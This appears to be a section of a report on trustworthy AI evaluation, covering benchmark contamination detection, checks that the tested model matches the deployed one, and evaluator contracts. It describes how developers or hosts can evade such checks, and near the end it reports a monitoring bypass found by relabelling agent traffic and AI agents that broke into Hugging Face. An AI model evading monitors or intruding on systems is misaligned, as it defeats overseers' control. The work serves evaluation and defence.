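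The order test works only if the published order is arbitrary. A file may number its questions or sort them by topic, and a model that has never seen it will then assign the published order a higher probability because that order makes more sense. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) ran the test on several models with about 7 billion parameters and, at a strict significance level of 0.001, flagged every one except the base version of Gemma. One of the benchmarks was XQuAD, which asks several questions about each passage, and keeping those questions together could produce a low p-value even if the model had never seen the benchmark. Oren and colleagues checked their own files by running the test on a model trained only on medical papers, which couldn't have seen the benchmarks. They also urged benchmark creators to shuffle the file before publishing it and to say that they did. Shuffling takes seconds, so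 evaluators who plan to publish their questions have little reason to skip it.

Even with a properly shuffled file, the test detects only copies that keep the questions in order. A developer that shuffles individual training examples, or trains on rewritten questions, could pass.

### Pooling evidence across a benchmark

Newer methods combine weak signals from many questions. *LLM Dataset Inference* compares a suspect set with a similar set that the model definitely hasn't seen. CoDeC checks whether showing the model other questions from the same benchmark makes it more confident about the next one. These examples should raise the model's confidence on unfamiliar material, but they do little for material it has memorised and can even lower it.

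Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested these two methods and a third on 25 models. Of the 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct. Some of the others were "uncertain" rather than wrong, but those are also of little use to an evaluator.

CoDeC marked every dataset as seen by the Pythia models, whose training data are public, so it was correct only for the half they had trained on. Dataset inference got 28 of 32 verdicts right on these models because the researchers had a closely matched unseen set for comparison. It did worse on OLMo 2, another open model, where each benchmark's test questions served as the unseen set. It flagged the practice questions of MMLU and DROP as seen at all three model sizes, although the developer hadn't trained on them. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the practice and test questions differ slightly in style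 or difficulty, and that the method detected the difference.

Yet Lau and colleagues report an AUC of 0.96 for the same CoDeC method. Both findings can be right, because the tasks differed. Lau and colleagues tested whether the method could distinguish texts in the training data from texts written later, while Zarzecki and colleagues often tested whether it could distinguish two halves of one dataset. The second task is much harder, and closer to what an evaluator needs when a developer says that it trained on the practice questions but not on the test questions.

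### Reinforcement learning and evasion

Methods that use a model's probabilities mostly rely on the model assigning unusually high probability to its training text. Training by imitation has this effect because it is designed to make the training text more likely. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct final answers. A developer can use test questions as these problems without showing the model a written solution.

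In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately added half the questions from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, to the reinforcement learning data of small open models. They did something similar with logic puzzles. Existing detectors, including Min-K%, performed close to guessing.

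The Self-Critique method asks the model to solve a problem, then solve it again in a different way. At each token, the evaluator measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If this pattern barely changes between the two attempts, the model seems stuck on one route, perhaps because training rewarded it. The method raised the AUC by up to 30% over the alternatives. But some problems have only one natural solution, so a model can repeat itself on those without having seen them. The evaluator also needs the token probabilities, which commercial services increasingly hide.

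Developers can hide contamination more easily than evaluators can find it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) contaminated reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and tried ten detectors on them. After further training, the detectors became less accurate, in some cases doing little better than chance, while the inflated scores remained. Developers routinely give models further training for ordinary reasons, so this can happen without intent to deceive. A clean result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model has not seen the test.

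### Asking the model to finish the question

An evaluator who can see only a model's answers can show the model the first half of a test question and ask for the rest. If the model supplies the second half word for word, including arbitrary details such as names and numbers, it has almost certainly seen the question. The evaluator should not use questions whose endings anyone could guess for this check.

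A model's failure to complete the question is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen it, because models forget the exact wording of most of what they train on, and some developers train them not to recite text. When Lau and colleagues gave their open models 50 tokens of a document and compared the next 50 tokens the models produced with the original, they got an AUC of 0.73 for whole datasets.

Lau and colleagues had more success with a method that has the model predict one token at a time, with and without similar documents in the prompt, and counts how often the documents change a right prediction to a wrong one or the reverse. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on the open models. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen datasets, it caught 89% of the seen ones. It would still produce many false alarms if contamination were uncommon. If 10 of 100 benchmarks were in a model's training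 data, for example, it would flag about 9 of those 10 and 4 or 5 of the other 90, so about a third of the flagged benchmarks would be false alarms. The unseen texts used to test the method were also all newer than the seen ones, which Lau and colleagues list as a limitation. They argue, plausibly, that a difference in dates wouldn't make helpful documents harm the model's predictions.

The method then largely failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied to the text instead of continuing it, so they produced the right token only about 1% of the time. On two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6, the method didn't clearly separate older datasets from ones from 2026. On all five models, MMLU, which has been public since about 2020, looked no more familiar than the new datasets. Lau and colleagues conclude that outputs alone can't prove that a developer trained on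 particular data.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known recent case involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from public software projects, and its evidence comes mostly from completion. In each task, the model gets the code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The original programmer's fix, called the gold patch, is also public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out what they remembered. All three (OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the gold patch (the reference fix) or task details for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number,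 Gemini produced the fault description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

GPT-5 had access to the answers while questioning the models, so it could have revealed them. OpenAI used a second model to check for this, and staff manually reviewed the published examples. These examples are strong evidence that the three models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected for each model or estimate how many points the exposure added to their scores.

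Some of its other evidence is more ambiguous. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a particular version of the software. It could have learned this from the project's release notes, as a human programmer might, without seeing the benchmark, but it still had information that the task was supposed to withhold.

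OpenAI also checked the quality of the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its older model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI reports that at least 59.4% had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions, although according to its fuller account, that figure also includes tasks with faulty descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a specific way of writing the fix, such as a function name that nobody could have known. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

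The two findings push scores in opposite directions, though people often conflate them. Flawed tasks lower scores by failing models that did the job properly, while exposure raises scores by letting models pass tasks they may not have been able to do. The 59.4% also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model kept failing. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The findings interact, since a model that remembers the required function name can pass a task that an equally able model would fail. High scores on the benchmark may then partly measure memory, and equally able models could score quite differently.

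OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its probing had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

### Comparing scores on old and fresh questions

An evaluator can also measure the inflation directly, without searching for traces. They write new questions that match the public ones in content and difficulty, and check whether the model does worse on them. This works whether the model saw the test in its original wording, in translation or through reinforcement learning, as long as the new questions really match.

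Suppose a model scores 82% on 500 public questions and 74% on 500 fresh ones. The gap is 8 points, and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √( 0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500 ) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 points. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap of this size, but the fresh questions may just be harder. To check, the evaluator runs a reference model that can't have seen either set, for example because its training ended before anyone wrote the public questions. It drops from 60% to 57%, which suggests that the fresh questions are about 3 points harder. That leaves an adjusted gap of 5 points:

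adjusted gap = (82 − 74) − (60 − 57) = 5

The reference model's scores are uncertain too, so if all the errors are independent, the margin grows to

1.96 × √( 0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 500 ) ≈ 0.080

The adjusted gap is therefore 5 points, with a margin of error of 8 points (−3 to 13). The evaluator hasn't shown contamination but also hasn't ruled out a large amount of it. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take nearly 1,300 questions in each set.

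Pairing the results item by item can tighten the margin without extra questions. Both models answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for everyone. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the reference model's mark (1 or 0) from the tested model's. The differences average 22 points on the public set and 17 on the fresh set, so the adjusted gap is still 5. But the shared difficulty now partly cancels, because the variance of each difference is

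Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2r √( Var(a) × Var(b) )

where a and b are the two models' marks and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.4, the margin falls from 8 points to about 6.2.

The evaluator can also write each fresh question as the twin of a public one, with the same steps but a different story and different numbers, and then compare the difference on each public question with the difference on its twin. If those differences also have a correlation of 0.4, the margin falls to about 4.8 points, so the interval around the gap of 5 just excludes zero. Both correlations are invented, and the second may be optimistic. In a real evaluation, the evaluator would calculate them from the models' marks. The choice of analysis belongs in the test plan because it can decide the verdict.

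Subtracting the reference model's 3-point drop assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores equally, but a model near the top of the scale may lose less. If the fresh questions cut both models' odds of success by the same proportion, the tested model should drop by about 2 points, and the adjusted gap becomes 6, with a margin between 6 and 7. The conclusion still holds, but only narrowly. A reference model that fails almost every question is even less useful because its score can hardly fall, and models old enough not to have seen the test are often that weak.

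Evaluators can also alter existing questions, such as by having a program change the numbers each time. This takes less work than writing new questions, but the altered ones vary much less than new ones could, and a model that has memorised the method will still do well. For arithmetic, a program can generate entirely new problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used this approach after several studies had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when their training rewarded random or wrong answers. The gains seldom appeared in other companies' models. The paper concluded that Qwen2.5's earlier training had probably included the usual benchmarks, which made those studies unreliable. Contamination can therefore mislead people about how to train a model as well as about how good it is.

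### What GSM1k found

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made the best-known comparison of this kind in 2024. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k without using language models. They discarded any problem that a second person answered differently.

Annotators also had trouble telling the new problems from GSM8k problems. When shown four GSM8k problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, and guessing would have given 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models that couldn't have trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

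In the final version of the paper, the worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. For a model scoring near 80%, the margin of error on such a gap is about 3 points, so luck can't explain the largest drops, though it may have added to them. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the leading models were good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that a developer kept the test out of its training data.

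Models with bigger drops also tended to assign higher probability to GSM8k's text, but the link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a relatively low probability. It may never have seen the test. Its developers may instead have trained it on similar problems, or chosen between versions by their GSM8k scores. An evaluator can't tell from the drop alone which of these happened, or whether the model was trained on the test itself. The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust the score, but an evaluator needs to know it before accusing a developer of training on the test.

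### What the evaluator may claim

| Check | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram search | The searched data contain text that overlaps with these questions | The searched data contain no overlap of that length; reworded copies are possible |
| Min-K% and similar tests | The model finds the questions more predictable than the comparison texts, and exposure is one possible reason | Nothing about exposure |
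| Order test | The model probably trained on the published file, provided the order was arbitrary | The model probably didn't train on many exact copies of the file; a single copy or reworded questions are possible |
| Completion | The model has memorised these particular questions, provided the prompts didn't give them away | Almost nothing |
| Fresh questions | The public score overstates how the model does on new questions of this kind, by the gap and its margin; the cause is unknown | Any inflation is probably no larger than the top of the interval |

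None of these results justifies calling a model "uncontaminated". In the worked example, an evaluator could write that the adjusted gap was 5 points, with an interval from −3 to 13, and that the data are compatible with either no inflation or a serious amount. "We found no significant evidence of contamination" would also be true, but many readers would take it to mean that there was none.

A negative result also needs some evidence that the method could have detected contamination. Oren and colleagues supplied this by contaminating a model themselves, and evaluators can do the same with a small open model and their own questions. A method that works on the small model may still fail on a larger one with different training, but failure on the small model would be a good reason to leave the check out of the report. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording what kind of copy the evaluator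 looked for, what access they had, which data they used to set the detector's cut-off, how often it raises false alarms, and how long the benchmark had been public before the model's training data ended. It also warns that a clean result applies only to past training data, since the next web crawl may pick up the test. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the check for each new checkpoint.

When the checks are inconclusive, as they usually will be, the evaluator can still report the fresh score before the public one. In the example, a reader who sees 74% before 82% is less likely to overestimate the model, whatever caused the gap.

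## Making sure the model tested is the model reported on

A score on fresh questions describes only the system that answered them. Readers will usually apply it to the product on sale, which may be a different system even if it has the same name. In the invented refusal test, any of the following could differ between the system tested and the product.

| Part of the system | What might differ | How it could affect the refusal rate |
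|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The developer trains the model further before release | Up or down |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) | The evaluator's account has none | Customers' version may refuse more |
| Safety filters (separate programs that block requests or replies) | The developer turns them off for the tester | Customers' version probably refuses more |
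| Tools | The product can search the web | The model may pass on material it didn't know |
| Reasoning budget | The tester's version can think for longer | It may see through more disguised requests |
| Compression of the weights | A host stores them at lower precision | Borderline replies may change |
| Routing | The product sends some requests to a smaller model | The smaller model may be less careful |

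Some differences between the tested model and the finished product are planned. A tester looking for dangerous abilities may want the filters turned off, or the developer may have only an early checkpoint to offer. These differences do no harm if the report describes them and nobody applies the score to the finished product.

A silent update is a change that nobody mentions to the evaluator. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which hosts offer models) every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of those tracked, which suggests a roughly 2% risk that an endpoint will change during a two-week test. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same. The two hosts that were asked about the changes declined to give details, though one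 said it made changes regularly.

In deliberate substitution, a provider knowingly answers with a different model from the one it names. Most research on this concerns hosts that save money by giving customers a cheaper model. Safety evaluators have more reason to worry that a developer will give them a more careful model than customers will get. They therefore have to compare the tested model with the public one, as well as check that the tested model stays the same during the test.

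### Two scores that belonged to a different model

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". This version ranked second, but people who downloaded Maverick got the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emoji, and fell to fifth place when the leaderboard adjusted for style.

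Meta had mentioned the experimental version, so the difference was planned but badly described. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Readers could easily take "experimental" to mean an early draft that the finished model would match or beat. Users reported uneven quality, which Meta's head of generative AI attributed to hosts still setting the model up. Such faults could have lost the standard version some votes, but it was still a different model from the one in the announcement. The Decoder points out that scores on the leaderboard often differ only slightly, so a drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

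The results for OpenAI's o3 are harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The ARC-AGI-1 scores of 75.7% and 87.5% mentioned earlier came from a preview in December 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, only the run that scored 75.7% stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium on the same semi-private set.

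OpenAI confirmed that it had released a different model from the preview. The released model could process images, had less compute available for each answer, and had extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model hadn't trained on it directly. Outsiders can't tell how much each difference contributed to the drop.

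The high-effort results could have misled a careless reader into thinking there was no drop. At that setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those were correct, which looks close to the preview's best score. But the tasks that came back first tended to be easier. If ARC Prize had counted the missing answers as wrong, as it did at medium effort, the score would have been about 30%. It left the high-effort results off its leaderboard and warned people not to report them. The word "low" could also have confused readers, because in December it referred to a limit on computing and in April to a setting that users could choose.

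On the day of the release, ARC Prize added a note to the December post saying that the released model wasn't the one it had tested. It published the new scores six days later.

### Recording the version

The easiest precaution is to request a dated version of the model. Developers often offer a general name that points to the newest version, along with dated names that should stay fixed. The evaluator should use a dated name in every request and save the identifier returned with each reply. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study that found widespread model substitution among unofficial resellers, also recommends recording the endpoint's full address, the date and the price tier. It advises researchers to archive the raw replies with their response times and token counts, so that others can investigate later.

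The identifier is only a label that the provider supplies. It helps if an engineer points the general name to a different model during a test, but a host can compress the weights or edit the system prompt without changing the label, and a dishonest host can return any label.

Hashes offer more protection. An evaluator can hash a file of weights in the same way as a test plan. For an open-weight model, the evaluator downloads the files, checks them against the developer's published hash, and runs the model themselves. For a closed model, the developer has to calculate the hash, preferably while the evaluator watches, and give it to the evaluator before the test. After the release, an auditor with access to the developer's servers can hash the weights in use and compare the result with the earlier hash.

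Compressing the weights changes the hash, so each compressed copy needs its own hash. The evaluator should also ask for hashes of the system prompt and the filter settings, because the hash of the weights doesn't cover them. A hash of a file on the developer's disk doesn't prove that the file produced the replies being tested.

### Repeating control prompts

An evaluator who can't inspect the servers can send the same prompts at different times and see whether the replies change:

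1. Before the test, choose about 20 control prompts that reveal nothing about the test questions, and fix all the settings.
2. Send each prompt ten times just before the first scored request, and save the replies.
3. Repeat this halfway through the test and after the last scored request.
4. Compare the three rounds. If the first two match but the third differs, the system probably changed in the second half.

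Some prompts are much more sensitive than others to changes in a model. When the temperature setting is zero, a model picks the most likely next token. For most prompts, one token is much more likely than the rest, so a small change to the weights doesn't affect the choice. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses such prompts, which it calls border inputs, to detect changes from the replies alone. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that needs only replies.

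Suppose a border input produces "yes" in 21 of 40 replies at the start, 19 of 40 in the middle and 35 of 40 at the end. The last jump is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9.5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator who compares 20 prompts separately needs a stricter threshold than for one, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

If the provider reveals token probabilities, monitoring is even cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents a method that needs the probabilities for only one token per request. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents.

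*Real Money, Fake Models* suggests a cruder check, in which researchers run a held-out benchmark in at least three separate sessions and flag the endpoint if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5% or its response times vary too much. The accuracy rule works only for a long benchmark. If each session used 100 new questions and the model's true accuracy was 60%, the standard deviation would exceed 5 points by chance about a third of the time.

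### Comparing samples of replies

Control prompts can reveal a change, but they can't show that the endpoint was serving the declared model to begin with. For that, the evaluator needs replies from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a two-sample test, which estimates whether two collections of replies came from the same source. In their main experiments, it worked as follows:

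1. Choose 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.
2. Collect an average of ten replies per prompt from the trusted copy, and the same from the endpoint, with identical settings.
3. Measure the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Calculate the average similarity within the trusted replies (A), within the endpoint's replies (B), and between the two collections (C).
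5. Combine these into a distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = A + B − 2C

6. Work out how large D would be by chance. One way is to mix all the replies, divide them at random into two new collections, and recalculate D many times. The p-value is the share of these random distances that are at least as large as the real one.

If both sources serve the same model, two replies from different collections should be about as similar as two from the same collection. If all three averages are 6 matching positions, D = 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. If the endpoint's replies instead average 9 matches with each other but only 5 with the trusted replies, D = 6 + 9 − 10 = 5.

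Gao and colleagues saw something like this in Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B. When they asked it to complete a book reference, all three of the replies they printed gave the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988. Three replies from Meta's own weights varied much more.

The test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. Its median power was 77.4% against models that were compressed or had a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) added to their text. Power was low against 16-bit weights, the mildest form of compression. The test nearly always detected a completely different model, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

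In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models. They accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both in at least five of ten repeats. They flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

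The companies hadn't necessarily cheated, because an error in how a host implements the sampling settings can also change the replies. A model whose replies differ also isn't always worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints' replies explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap in their accuracy.

One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that Together knew nothing about the work until publication. The researchers also released their code and a million replies, so others can check much of the work.

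An evaluator without access to the weights can compare replies from the first day of the test with replies from the last day, and later with replies from the public product, bought through an ordinary account. The comparison with the public product can expose a developer that gave the evaluator special treatment, unless the developer also recognised the ordinary account as the evaluator's.

### How a provider can beat the comparison

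In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to defeat such checks. They simulated a provider that answered 20% of requests with an 8-bit compressed version of a large Llama model and the rest with the original. Gao's test detected this about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider. On smaller models, it rarely detected the substitution even when every reply came from the compressed version, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported.

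The test can also raise false alarms, because hosts run the same model with different software. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts with randomness turned off, and the outputs never exactly matched those from the same models on their own machines.

Other checks were no better at detecting compression. A model can often name its family when asked, but rarely its size or precision, and a host can make it claim another identity by adding "You are LLaMA" to the system prompt. Compression barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so evaluators should write control prompts that look like ordinary requests.

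Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a host determined to cheat. Researchers have since tried to distinguish substitution from ordinary differences in configuration. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts choose their own temperature, system prompt and software, usually without documenting them, and that comparing a host with a single reference setup would confuse these choices with substitution. It still treats substitution as hard to detect when the rate is low.

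*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a different model 78% of the time, a change between minimum and high reasoning effort 61% of the time, and a small change in temperature 8% of the time. For a customer looking for fraud, flagging a change in reasoning effort is a false alarm, but an evaluator would want to know about the change because effort can affect scores. The released o3, for example, scored 12 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort than at low.

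Occasional substitution has a limited effect on a total score, but it can still affect whether a model passes. If 10% of the replies in the refusal test came from a model that refuses 86% of requests instead of 96%, the expected refusal rate would fall by one percentage point, to 95%. This is exactly the invented model's threshold, so it would have roughly even odds of passing.

### What attestation adds

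With attestation, the evaluator does not have to infer the model's identity from its replies. The provider has to cooperate, using either secure hardware or a mathematical proof.

The hardware option is to run the evaluation in an enclave, like those that hide test questions from a developer. The enclave can calculate a hash of the weights as it loads them and include it in the attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks this way, so that auditors and users can verify the results without seeing confidential data or weights. If the public service also ran in an enclave, customers could compare its hash with the one in the evaluation report. That comparison would have immediately shown that the Maverick model tested was different from the one released.

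The slowdown seems manageable, at least for small models. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the enclave cut output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%. With one request at a time it cut output by 15%, but commercial hosts usually serve many customers together. Users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and someone with physical control of a machine may be able to tamper with it. *Attestable Audits* cites BadRAM, a practical attack that makes two memory addresses point to the same location.

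A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware and lets a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers involved. In the scheme that *NanoZK* (2026) describes, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which serves the same purpose as a hash. An auditor then sends a prompt, receives a reply with a proof, and accepts the reply only if the proof matches the commitment.

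These proofs are slow to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the proof took 388 seconds to make and about 2 seconds to check. At that rate, making proofs for the 500 requests in the refusal test would take about 54 hours. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes just under 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

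*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can support the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 while keeping proof size and verification time constant. This makes the auditor's job easier, but the provider still has to generate the proofs.

The evaluator can save time by asking for proofs of only some replies, chosen at random after the provider has sent them all. If 10% of the replies came from another model, 20 proofs would include at least one of them with probability

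1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

At zkLLM's speed on the 7-billion-parameter model, the 20 proofs would take a little over two hours. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a method that takes milliseconds. It checks values along one path through the calculation, so a single check gives weaker assurance than a full proof.

A proof also has to refer to the right weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* warns that some systems prove only that some set of weights would produce the output, not that the provider used the declared model's weights. The evaluator therefore needs a commitment to the checkpoint under test and has to check every proof against it.

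Secure hardware and proofs cover only the attested calculation. A developer could add a filter on another server, or send most customers to a second service that doesn't use attestation. The attestation would also be valid if the model had trained on the test questions, or if an evaluator later scored its replies too generously.

### When a change voids the result

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want auditors to state the assumptions their findings depend on, and the findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The evaluator should set these conditions, called obsolescence criteria, in the test plan, before anyone knows whether the result is favorable.

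Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, already has rules of this kind. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score listed on the site at an early release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release publicly. The public release must follow within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, or the developer withdraws access within 30 days, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. These rules would have covered Maverick, though they still rely on someone noticing that the released model is different.

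For the refusal test, the criteria might be:

| Change | During the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Start again on one version | Result lapses until the evaluator repeats the test |
| System prompt, filters, tools, reasoning budget or routing | Restore the old setup and repeat the affected requests, or start again | Result lapses |
| Compression or hosting | Restore the old setup and repeat the affected requests | Repeat the control prompts; result lapses if the replies differ |
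| A change the provider won't explain | Treat as a new checkpoint | Treat as a new checkpoint |
| Price or product name only | No effect | No effect |

Developers could object that they update products so often that strict criteria would leave hardly any valid results. They can partly solve this by keeping the tested version available alongside newer ones. An evaluator could also let a result stand after a minor update if a partial rerun gives a similar score. But with 100 requests and a refusal rate of about 96%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the rerun can't reliably distinguish 96% from 93%. It makes more sense to repeat all 500 requests, since the test is automated. If a study with human participants is too expensive to repeat, the report should name the version tested and say that the findings may not apply to later ones.

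A log for the refusal test might read:

At 09:00 on 2 June, we ran control round 1, with 20 prompts and ten replies to each. We requested the version dated 28 May in every call, and the developer had given us hashes of the weights, system prompt and filter settings. We ran round 2 at 14:00 on 3 June, after request 250, and found no difference from round 1 (p = 0.41). In round 3, at 11:30 on 4 June, after request 500, the replies differed from round 2 (p = 0.001), though the version identifier hadn't changed. We asked the developer for an explanation before scoring any replies. On 5 June, the developer said it had moved our account to servers with 8-bit weights at 22:00 on 3 June, just after request 320, and had since moved us back. Round 4 showed no difference from round 1 (p = 0.56), and we repeated the last 180 requests, as the plan required. On 6 June, we counted refusals to 481 of 500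 requests (96.2%) with the original replies and 478 (95.6%) with the repeated ones. The second figure is the result under the plan, and the report gives both. When the model went on sale on 24 June, we sent the control prompts through an ordinary paid account and found no difference from round 1 (p = 0.33).

The control rounds alone show only that the change probably came between requests 250 and 500. If the developer had refused to say when it moved the account, the evaluator would have had to repeat 250 requests instead of 180. The high p-values in the other rounds are limited evidence that the model was unchanged, because Gao's test used slightly more replies than each of these rounds and typically still missed a compressed or watermarked model almost a quarter of the time.

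## Handling access, deadlines and the developer's comments on the draft

An evaluator with fresh questions and the right checkpoint still depends on the developer for access, time and often permission to publish. A developer can use any of these to influence the findings without asking anyone to change a score. It could close the evaluator's account once the results look poor, or allow three days for a job that takes two weeks. The best time to prevent this is before the work starts, when neither side knows the results and the evaluator can still turn the job down.

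| What the developer could do | Contract term that answers it |
|---|---|
| Narrow or withdraw access after an awkward finding | Access equal to that of a named internal team until the report is out; written reasons for every refusal |
| Leave too little time | A minimum period that starts when the accounts work, with lost days added on |
| Hand over selected records | The evaluator draws the sample; the developer states in writing how it compiled each dataset |
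| Treat the findings themselves as confidential | A short, closed list of confidential categories; the evaluator may always publish the terms of the engagement |
| Press for softer wording | Editorial control stays with the evaluator; the developer comments only in writing |
| Block the report | No right of approval; the evaluator may publish once a fixed comment period ends |

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose several of these terms in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

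### Access and refusals

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The staff member found several new weaknesses. In one, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read replies would have had little chance of finding it. But one person examining part of a system for three weeks will have missed things, so the lack of other findings isn't strong evidence that the rest was sound.

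METR had less access at OpenAI. In July and August, two of its staff and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days there investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. They could read the reasons that the agents under investigation had written down, but they couldn't change the situation to see whether the model behaved differently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for investigators to be able to run such tests, see complete transcripts and interview staff.

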